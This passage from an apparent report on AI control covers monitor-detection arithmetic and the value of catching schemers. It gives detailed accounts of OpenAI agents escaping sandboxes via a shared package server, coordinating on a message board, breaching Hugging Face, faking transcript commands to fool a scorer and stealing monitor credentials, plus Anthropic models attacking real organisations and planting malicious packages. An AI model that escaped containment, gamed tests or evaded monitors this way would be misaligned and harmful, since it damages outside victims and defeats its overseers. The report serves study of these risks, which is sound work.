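|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
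| 3 | 51% | 73% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 4% |

The same monitor lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points for the one-act plan and by 89 for the ten-act plan. Partial oversight and a reliable response therefore help most against slow or repeated harm. Responding to every catch instead of half of them has the same effect as doubling the monitor's chance of catching each act, and it may be much easier. A company could decide in advance who has the authority to shut the AI down. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* recommends committing in advance because many people will oppose a shutdown when the time comes, including customers whose contracts penalise the company for an interruption.

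The table counts only finished plans, so it treats a plan stopped after nine of its ten acts as harmless. Slow harm often builds up with each act. If each of the ten acts does 10 units of harm, and the company blocks the act it catches and all later ones, expected harm falls from 100 units to about 36. If the company responds to only half of its catches, expected harm falls to about 59. If a single act does all 100 units of harm, expected harm is still 80 even when the company responds to every catch.

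These figures assume that the monitor has an independent chance of catching each act. If a blind spot covers every act in a plan, most of the benefit is lost, as with correlated layers. For example, a monitor might miss every act in half of all plans and have a 40 per cent chance of catching each act in the other half. It would still catch 20 per cent of acts on average, but a ten-act plan would go undetected about 50 per cent of the time.

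Small acts may also be harder to recognise than large ones. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* separates *acute* failures, where investigating a single action shows that it is clearly an attack, from *chronic* ones, where only a pattern over many actions reveals that the AI is hostile. Slightly distorting research results every week would be a chronic failure. If the monitor's chance of catching each small act is 2 per cent instead of 20, a ten-act plan goes unseen 82 per cent of the time, about as often as the single large act. For repetition to make detection more likely in such cases, someone at the company needs to look at the acts together.

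The people who set an AI's permissions partly determine how many steps it needs to do harm. If an AI can both write a payment order and approve it, it can steal the money in one step. If it can only write orders, and the company caps the size of each, the same theft takes many steps and the monitor has many chances to notice. Containment can therefore make a mediocre monitor much more useful, even if no single restriction would stop the theft.

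### What a company gains from a catch

Control researchers count a caught escape attempt as a success, even though it shows that the AI is probably hostile. Pessimists often point out that people may have only one chance to get their safeguards right. *Catching AIs red-handed* argues that the AI is in a similar position, since a failed attempt may ruin its later chances. The developer might stop using the model, and clear evidence of hostility could persuade governments to act.

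The repeated-acts calculation changes if people learn from each catch. Suppose safeguards catch 99 per cent of escape attempts and the rest succeed. If nothing changes after a catch, an AI that makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of escaping. If each catch halves the next attempt's chance of success, the chance of escaping over the same 100 attempts is about 2 per cent.

A developer may even be safer after discovering that its AI is hostile. In an example from *Catching AIs red-handed*, a company thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that its model is scheming and a 10 per cent chance that a scheming model would escape, so the overall risk of escape is 2.5 per cent. The company then catches an attempt, finds that several safeguards would each have stopped it, and strengthens them further. It is now sure that the model is scheming but estimates the risk of escape at 2 per cent, slightly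 lower than before.

This result depends on how suspicious the company was beforehand. If it had put the chance of scheming at 1 per cent, its estimate of the total risk would have risen from 0.1 to 2 per cent. In both cases the safeguards look five times better after the catch, which outweighs a fourfold rise in the probability of scheming but not a hundredfold one. The more trusting company has still gained from the catch, because its earlier estimate was far too low.

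Developers may also keep using a model after they catch it scheming. *Handling schemers* recommends that the company disclose the evidence and halt virtually all use of models at least as capable until independent experts agree that using them again is the best way to reduce risk. Redwood Research doubts that companies would be this responsible. If a company kept using the model with similar safeguards but learned from each catch, the further risk might be one to five times the risk it had taken before the first catch. This estimate is a guess, but it implies that catching the model can be valuable even without a shutdown, though the company may still be in serious danger.

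A catch also has to be convincing evidence that the model is hostile. A model that misses a flaw in code may be sabotaging the project or just making a mistake, and it could take a long investigation to prove which. According to *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a report on the field's annual conference, OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents and has found several kinds of misbehaviour, but no scheming. So most catches today provide little evidence about hostile intent, though people can still use them to learn which safeguards to repair.

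### An AI that waits

A patient AI would behave well until it expected to succeed, so there would be no earlier attempts to catch. It would also prefer one decisive act to a long series of risky ones. This is the case in the first row of the table, where the monitor helps least.

*Catching AIs red-handed* shows how much patience helps the AI. Suppose a company carefully checks the first 0.25 per cent of a model's work. If the model makes 1,000 attempts at random times, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one falls in the checked part. If it makes only one attempt, the chance is 0.25 per cent. A clean record in early use is therefore good evidence that the AI is not reckless, but it does almost nothing to rule out a patient attacker. Redwood Research accepts that a scheming model might attack very rarely.

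Waiting also has drawbacks for the AI. Its developer may retrain it, replace it or improve the safeguards before a good opportunity comes. It must also judge its chances with limited knowledge of the safeguards and no practice against them, while the people who test them can learn from failed attempts and try again. An AI that overestimates its chances will attack too early, and the company may catch it.

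Oversight also protects people during the wait. If the AI does harmless work for two years because it expects the monitor to catch any misbehavior, the monitor has prevented two years of harm without catching anything. Redwood Research considers this acceptable, provided the AI never succeeds. The protection may end when the company gives the AI broader permissions or replaces it with a more capable version, so each change is a reason to retest the safeguards.

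### Wentworth's objection

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2025) objects to the field's priorities in *The Case Against AI Control Research*. He argues that scheming by early powerful AI is a small share of total extinction risk. Control researchers hope to use such an AI, at roughly human level, to work out how to make a later superintelligence safe. Wentworth thinks the superintelligence is much more likely to kill people, and that the early AI will mostly fail in some way other than scheming.

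In the path to disaster that Wentworth considers typical, the early AI isn't hostile. Researchers ask it how to align a superintelligence, and it produces what Wentworth calls "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Monitoring for sabotage wouldn't catch the error, and the researchers can't easily check the answer themselves, since a full test would mean building the superintelligence. They believe they have solved the problem, so they build the superintelligence and lose control of it.

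Many researchers put the chance of disaster at 2 to 20 per cent because they think that is how likely an early AI is to scheme successfully. Wentworth finds this range sensible for scheming alone, but disagrees with them about how much risk remains from other dangers.

Suppose control would cut the risk that early scheming causes a catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent, as the box did in the example with other developers' unboxed AIs. The table compares this with research that cuts the later risk from superintelligence by 5 percentage points. The numbers are invented.

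| Later risk from superintelligence | Survive both stages | With control | With later risk cut by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72% | 76% | 76.5% |
| 90% | 9% | 9.5% | 13.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% |

If the later risk is 20 per cent, the two kinds of research are worth about the same. If it is 90 per cent, control adds half a percentage point and the other research adds 4.5. Wentworth's case is therefore most convincing to someone who already thinks superintelligence is nearly certain to end in disaster. It also assumes that a 5-point cut is about equally easy at either stage, and nobody knows whether that is true.

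Shlegeris replied that these are real limits of control, but that they don't show it should receive less than, say, 20 per cent of all safety research effort. He thinks that stopping an early AI from escaping or massively sabotaging research is robustly good. He also counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control. If this worked, control would also lower the later risk, an effect the table leaves out. But control would not make an honest model's bad research good, and Shlegeris considers that a separate problem.

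Another participant worried that developers would use the same methods to build superintelligence faster. Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, though he didn't say it was wrong. About eight months after the exchange, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement, whether scheming by early AI is likely and hard to fix, but had never debated it.

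Their dispute is about how to divide research effort, whereas a company that already runs a capable AI has to decide whether to guard against it. Even Wentworth's figures for early scheming would justify considerable spending on precautions.

### How long the approach can work

Advocates of control do not expect it to work against every AI. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* calls the approach "fundamentally limited" because it depends on people and weaker, more trusted AI systems to check the strongest ones. If the gap in ability becomes too wide, the checkers will miss dangerous actions, and the people who test the safeguards will no longer think of everything the AI might try. Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, likewise considers strategies beyond human ability the central challenge in restricting what an AI can do. Redwood Research concludes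 that developers will eventually need another approach, most obviously building models that do not scheme.

The decline could be gradual. In his reply to Wentworth, Shlegeris said that control probably still reduces risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, a phrase he admitted was vague. In the repeated-acts example, if the monitor's chance of catching each act fell from 20 to 5 per cent, a ten-act plan would succeed 60 per cent of the time instead of 11, so the monitor would still stop 40 per cent of such plans.

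In 2026, specialists disagreed about how close the limit was. *ControlConf 2026* reports that several talks at the control conference in April used a forecast giving a one-in-four chance of superintelligence by mid-2029, and that nearly all the main speakers agreed that most of the risk still lay in the future. Some also warned that current methods could become obsolete sooner, for instance if developers could no longer read a model's reasoning.

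By November, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, expected much less time. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He thought people would quite likely become unable to control their systems at some point during a rapid series of improvements, and put the risk of an AI takeover within the year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

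A short period between useful AI and uncontrollable AI would leave developers little time to learn from the escape attempts they catch. Christiano also doubts that they could easily stop. He fears that if a company held back a very powerful system for safety reasons, someone might steal the system or the methods behind it. He also thinks developers are probably not ready to notice trouble and respond properly. A company in that position might catch its AI trying to escape and still keep running it.

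## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged the company's AI agents for misusing an internal service during a hacking test. Staff investigated and let the test continue. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with safeguards in place. These estimates come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation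 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

### Warnings between May and July

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox that was supposed to isolate it from the internet and, in most tests, from other agents. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use a package server, an internal service that stores software packages and fetches new ones from the internet. Many sandboxes shared this server and a single credential for it.

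OpenAI's technical report describes how agents began to misuse the package server during training. On 8 May, an agent received a task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It attacked the server to try to get online and failed, but in the process it stored a file there. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a file that was missing from its task. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server.

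An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next incident, in July, did not know about the board or what it meant that agents were communicating.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

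The agents carried on for another seven days, until their traffic overloaded the server. A second alert, on 5 July, led staff to discover the administrator-level break-in. They took the server offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness the agents had used. A rebuilt server was running by 6 July, and the hacking tests restarted on 7 July.

Rebuilding the server erased the message board, but it did not change what the models had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents had the board and unintended internet access, and later found that this training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task. Agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board later that day.

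The decision of 27 June was a graded judgement: agents had crossed a boundary, but staff did not think the breach serious enough to end the test. However, staff did not know how far the agents had got. The agents already controlled the server, which staff discovered only on 5 July. When the extent of a breach is unknown, it makes sense to assume the worst in deciding whether to pause, because a pause does little harm and is easy to reverse. A graded estimate can be made once the facts are known. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. If its teams receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

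### The intrusion, boundary by boundary

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One of them then tried to connect to the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. The agent got out through the package server instead, a route those controls did not cover.

Agents next took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as an outside base. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials that were already exposed online and posted them on the message board. The following day, agents obtained secrets from Hugging Face's *production workers*, the machines that process datasets for its live service, then ran their own code on those machines. In under 13 hours, they expanded their access from one worker to administrator or machine level in several clusters,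 which are groups of computers managed together.

| Boundary | What it was meant to stop | What agents reached | What still held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation between agents | Agents in different runs sharing information | A message board with about 1,200 agents | Most of the agents in the test never took part |
| Sandbox and network limits | Access to the internet | The internet, through the package server | The block on direct connections |
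| Customer's application on Modal | Outsiders taking control of it | Full control of the application | Modal's own platform |
| Hugging Face's production workers | Outsiders running their own code | 41 workers, and full control of at least one machine | Some refusals of wider access |
| Hugging Face's internal systems | Movement from the workers to everything else | Administrator-level access to a cluster, four private code repositories, many credentials | Public models, datasets and software packages |
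| OpenAI's research systems | Movement from the package server to other systems | Administrator control of a cluster, 956 stored secrets | Customer data and products |

Wijk and colleagues count more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The earliest actions took place on the outside base, before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems.

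The agents left much of Hugging Face untouched. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and says the company checked its published software and found it clean. According to the later timeline that Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

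Two other attempts could have spread much further. On 13 July, agents altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and opened a draft proposal to adopt the change. The proposal was closed without merging, though OpenAI doesn't specify whether by a defender or an agent, so the change never reached the live service. In OpenAI's systems, an agent replaced the stored copy of a trusted software image, a ready-made package from which computers start programs. Any test machine that requested the image could have run the agent's version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

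### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with its AI-assisted monitoring and locked the agents out on 13 July. The agents had done most of their damage over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff used an open-weight model on their own computers instead. When the company announced the intrusion on 16 July, it still did not know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

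On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity around the package server. By then, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a different internal model found secret material left behind by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. A compromise can therefore outlast the agents that caused it if nobody finds what they left.

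The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from a protected store, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also took full control of one of the machines beneath the package server.

OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials because its attacker had used them. From this, OpenAI realised on 20 July that the attacker was its own agents, and it announced this the next day.

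The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before the alert, so OpenAI's monitoring did nothing to stop it. OpenAI believes its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but the earlier alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in and didn't prevent it.

### Certainty, spread and severity

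The incident supports the claim that capable agents will eventually get out of a sandbox. Agents got online in May, lost their access when OpenAI rebuilt the server in July, and regained it within about two days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and their number probably mattered as much as their skill. If each of 10,000 agents independently has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.995 per cent. If the agents share a message board, the rest can then use the same way out.

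The sandbox also lacked several of OpenAI's usual protections. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its commercial coding product, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. If the chance of escape for each agent in the example fell from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the chance of at least one escape would be 9.5 per cent. The instructions and software work by improving the model's conduct, so they might do much less against a model determined to escape.

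The agents gained wide but incomplete access to Hugging Face's systems. They obtained credentials for databases, cloud services, the internal messaging platform and the company's private network. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a worker and could read information about that machine, but the system denied its requests for wider access and other secrets.

A layer of security can also hold without blocking the route that attackers use. After the rebuild, agents tried and failed to regain administrator control of OpenAI's package server on 9 July, and succeeded only on 13 July. The repairs delayed them by several days but did little to protect Hugging Face, because the agents didn't need administrator control to get from the package server to the internet.

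The package server was the common cause of several failures. It connected agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart, gave them a way to reach the internet, and let them pass on the credentials they stole. The separation between agents and the block on internet access both depended on this server, although a diagram would show them as two layers.

The agents did real harm, but much less than their access would have allowed. They destroyed no models and, as far as anyone has found, planted nothing in the software that Hugging Face distributes. Hugging Face could rebuild its machines and replace its credentials, but it could not undo the copying of its private code. At least one agent also put rows from a private dataset into a public one.

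### Layers or a narrow aim

The agents did little damage, which is more reassuring if security barriers stopped them, because the same barriers might stop a more hostile intruder. If the agents weren't trying to do more, the incident is weaker evidence that the barriers work.

Most of the agents aimed to cheat on their test. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool this scorer. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

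Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. For about 60, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Hugging Face had inferred from its own logs that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Both explanations describe a narrow aim, but 66 of the 100 agents also expressed a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure. Agents may seek that kind of access for almost any goal, including much more dangerous ones.

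A few agents also held back on ethical grounds. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to do either, although it continued to attack. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in, often after acknowledging that the attack was outside their task.

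Chance or some unexplained cause also helped reduce the agents' activity. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators' AI had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process ended them but do not know what it was. Activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

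This evidence suggests that Hugging Face's response shortened the intrusion, but that the agents' goal did the most to limit the damage. By 12 July, the agents had enough access to cause serious disruption, and no known barrier would have prevented all of it.

One mild incident is weak evidence of how often an intrusion like this would turn out badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intrusion does 1 unit of harm if the agents are trying to cheat on a test and 100 units if they are trying to destroy or take control of things. If one intrusion in 100 is of the second kind, expected harm is about 2 units. If one in ten is, it is 10.9. A mild incident would be 99 per cent likely under the first assumption and 90 per cent likely under the second, so seeing one barely helps to choose between them.

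The METR and Redwood inquiry could not settle the matter either. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the agreed scope excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the compromise extended, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded everything after 13 July, so they did not examine the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

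Wijk and colleagues also had far more material than people could read, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They found no case in which the model lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

The records may be unreliable in places. Agents had faked commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, so the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The faked commands that investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. But people use the same transcripts to investigate incidents, so an agent that learned to fake them well could also weaken the monitoring layer.

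### Three readings of the incident

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and draws a graded lesson from it. Its technical report recommends several overlapping, independent controls for preventing an attack, several for detecting it and several for limiting its effects. In the company's new design, one set of network controls surrounds the sandbox and a separate set surrounds the whole cluster, so agents that defeat one set still face the other. OpenAI also removed the package server from the research environment.

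OpenAI has an obvious interest in describing the problem as one that better engineering can solve. Early on, though, some security specialists suspected it of exaggerating the incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warned that a story about a model escaping and hacking a partner also advertises the model's capability, and advised readers to treat OpenAI's claims as marketing until someone corroborated them. Hugging Face's logs and the METR inquiry have since corroborated much of the account. The same commentary described the hacking techniques as mundane, but considered it new that an agent had combined them without human direction.

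Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was much more pessimistic in a personal assessment. Cotra compared the incident with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, such as a single agent editing a test so that it would pass or opening an answer file it was not supposed to see. Cotra wrote that, relative to those cases, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, one that begins with agents taking over the AI company.

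Cotra's figure measures how far agents had moved in the scale of their projects, their cooperation, their ambition and their willingness to deceive. It is not a probability. Cotra thought another jump of that size could lead agents to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that they would probably be capable of this within six months. They might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while staff handed them more and more work.

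This assessment is also graded, although its end point is total. Nobody has defined the scale, so "50 per cent" can't be checked the way a threshold in an incident-reporting law could be. The second half of the distance may also be harder than the first. The agents made little effort to hide from people, and OpenAI could shut them down once it understood what they were doing. But they had learned to fake parts of their transcripts and had obtained credentials for a monitoring tool, both of which would help a group of agents that wanted to hide.

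Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, disputes the premise that the agents escaped from a secure environment, arguing that the environment was never sealed. OpenAI's description largely supports this. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could all reach a server that did. On this reading, the incident shows what happens when a company connects a sandbox to the outside world, and is weak evidence about sandboxes with no connection.

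Khlaaf's point limits what the incident can prove about certainty, but it doesn't make the agents less dangerous. Companies connect their sandboxes to other services because agents need those services to do useful work, and most organisations have systems no better sealed than this one. Khlaaf's point also doesn't settle who is to blame. Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet, and asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI under computer misuse law.

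### A second escape, in September

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI model was training on an information-search task and was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough.

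This time the monitoring system flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's report on the case. But the automatic mechanism that should have ended the run failed, and staff did not stop it by hand until two and a half hours later. A later review found that the monitoring had missed other attempts to use the same gap.

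OpenAI's *safety case*, its argument that the system was safe enough to run, relied on two layers. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false and the second was only partly true. Even if both layers had worked as planned, the safety case would still have needed a third, a reliable way to stop the run.

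OpenAI responded far more strongly than it had in June. It stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It also added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have kept this agent off the internet. It planned to restart training from scratch to remove the model's tendency to misbehave.

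No report describes serious harm from the September escape, but two and a half hours is a long time for agents like these. On 19 July, the agents read the 956 secrets within two hours and 40 minutes of OpenAI's first alert.

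## Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had to find their own way out of their sandboxes, the Claude models had an open internet connection that the tests were not supposed to have.

Each test was a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a flag from a machine in a fictional network. The security firm Irregular built the exercises, and Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies left the internet connection open, and neither noticed.

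Anthropic had also switched off the classifiers and monitoring that normally prevent misuse, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The models kept their safety training, but their own behavior was almost the only remaining protection for computers outside the exercise.

| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | Effect on real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (early version) | It had accidentally cut off its own target | Administrator access to an outsider's machine, stolen credentials, one person's private information read | It used up its token budget |
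| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | Stolen credentials, access to several hundred rows of live data, a deleted user account | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | It planned to plant software that the fictional company would install | A malicious package that 15 systems ran, and entry to a security company's database | The session timed out |
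| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Entry to one company's application | The model stopped by itself |

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Among 141,006 runs in which a model might have got online, Anthropic found six in which the model had attacked outsiders, or about one in 23,500. In August it found a seventh, by Opus 4.6, in records that the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

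The low rate is weak evidence of how well the models would behave when tempted, because most of them probably had no reason to leave the exercise. In three of the four incidents, the model looked elsewhere only after it had lost its target or failed to find the flag.

A working way to give up might have prevented two of the incidents. Opus 4.6 tried to end its task when it found that the target was gone, but another misconfiguration made the command fail. It tried seven more times before the session ended. Anthropic later reran the research model's task and added an instruction that it could stop without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up every time, within four turns of finding that its target had shut down.

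### What limited the damage

The network boundary failed completely, but the harm was still a matter of degree. Mythos 5 decided early on to publish its package on PyPI, the public library most programmers install Python software from. Opening an account there required an email address, which usually required a phone number, and the model looked for money to buy one. These ordinary obstacles delayed it for more than 1,300 of its roughly 1,900 actions.

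The runs in the four incidents each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a person watching Mythos 5 would probably have had hours to stop it before it published anything, but nobody was watching. PyPI removed the package in under an hour.

Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malicious code. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database. The same package could have done much more damage on ordinary users' computers.

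When Anthropic published its first account on 30 July, it had reached two of the three affected organisations it then knew about, and neither had detected the intrusion.

### The model that stopped

The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it recognised the company as real, declared it out of scope and stopped without prompting.

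Mythos 5 had raised the same question much earlier. In its reasoning, it first called publishing the package on the real internet "NOT okay", then concluded that the internet was simulated. When security scanners installed the package, the model treated them as scripted parts of the exercise.

In July, Anthropic found the contrast somewhat reassuring because the research model was the newest of the three it had examined. It then replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company, allowing up to ten actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of the replays, and Anthropic now says the model's original restraint may have been luck.

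A model with a small chance of stopping at each step may still stop eventually. If the research model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, the chance that it would stop would be 43 per cent within 100 actions and 94 per cent within 500. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth, and even a model that stops after 500 actions may already have done a lot of harm.

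### Reruns with edited evidence

To find out what drove the models' decisions, Anthropic cut the transcripts off at chosen points, changed what the model had just seen, and let it continue. In the longer reruns, another AI model simulated the results of commands, so the commands affected no real systems.

| What Mythos 5 saw in the rerun | What it did |
|---|---|
| Signs that the internet was real, as it was about to commit to its plan | It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (45%) |
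| A plain statement that it had reached the public internet | It never used the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of reruns |
| A reminder of the permitted targets, immediately before it acted | It stopped in 90% of reruns |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |
| No reminder | It never stopped |

Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In reruns of the original situation, it engaged with the company's system about 69 per cent of the time. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the system forbidding access cut the figure to about 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read data. A firm prohibition in the instructions cut the figure to zero.

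For both models, a clear rule was more effective than clues about the situation. The original instructions contained a false claim about the environment and no rule about where the models could search. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This improvement is easy to make, but it relies on the model's obedience, and Mythos 5's obedience weakened within three turns.

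Evidence from a separate incident suggests that even an explicit prohibition can fail. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute discovered that models had acted against real people during one of its hacking tests, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, reran the attack in simulation with an edited version of the summary the model used to keep track of its work.

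Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 reruns, even with 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Yet when the investigators asked it directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still continued in 3 of 25 reruns. They note that such a rule would normally appear in the instructions, where it might have more effect.

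### A simulated replication

Reruns begin after the model has already taken steps towards an attack. To test models from the start, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. In a second set of tasks, which also covered ordinary software work, it counted attempts to cross a sandbox boundary.

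Järviniemi and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 simulated hacking scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The table compares Mythos 5 with two newer models.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempt to leave the sandbox (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
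| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

The newer models did much better in all three tests, but their rates range from a third of runs to almost none. Part of this gap arises because Anthropic's first measure includes several kinds of harm, while the last column covers only the final stage of one kind of attack. The ranking is therefore more informative than any single percentage, though Anthropic has reservations about its finer details.

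Anthropic gives several reasons for caution in applying its simulation results to the real world. The AI system that ran the simulations tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear permissions. The models also took severely harmful action only when their reasoning treated the environment, or the people in it, as fake. In a simulation they were right, so the same models might behave better when the people are real. But one can't count on this, because Mythos 5 also concluded that its environment was fake when it was on the real internet.

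Simulations can also make a model look safer than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 rarely considered whether its alignment was being tested (2 per cent of runs), while more recent Anthropic models did so much more often. The newer models' lower rates of misconduct may reflect better conduct, a better ability to recognise tests, or both.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in a test on the live internet, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. That is far below 82 per cent, but it is a poor record for a safeguard that has to work alone. In all, AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, across 122 runs of several models.

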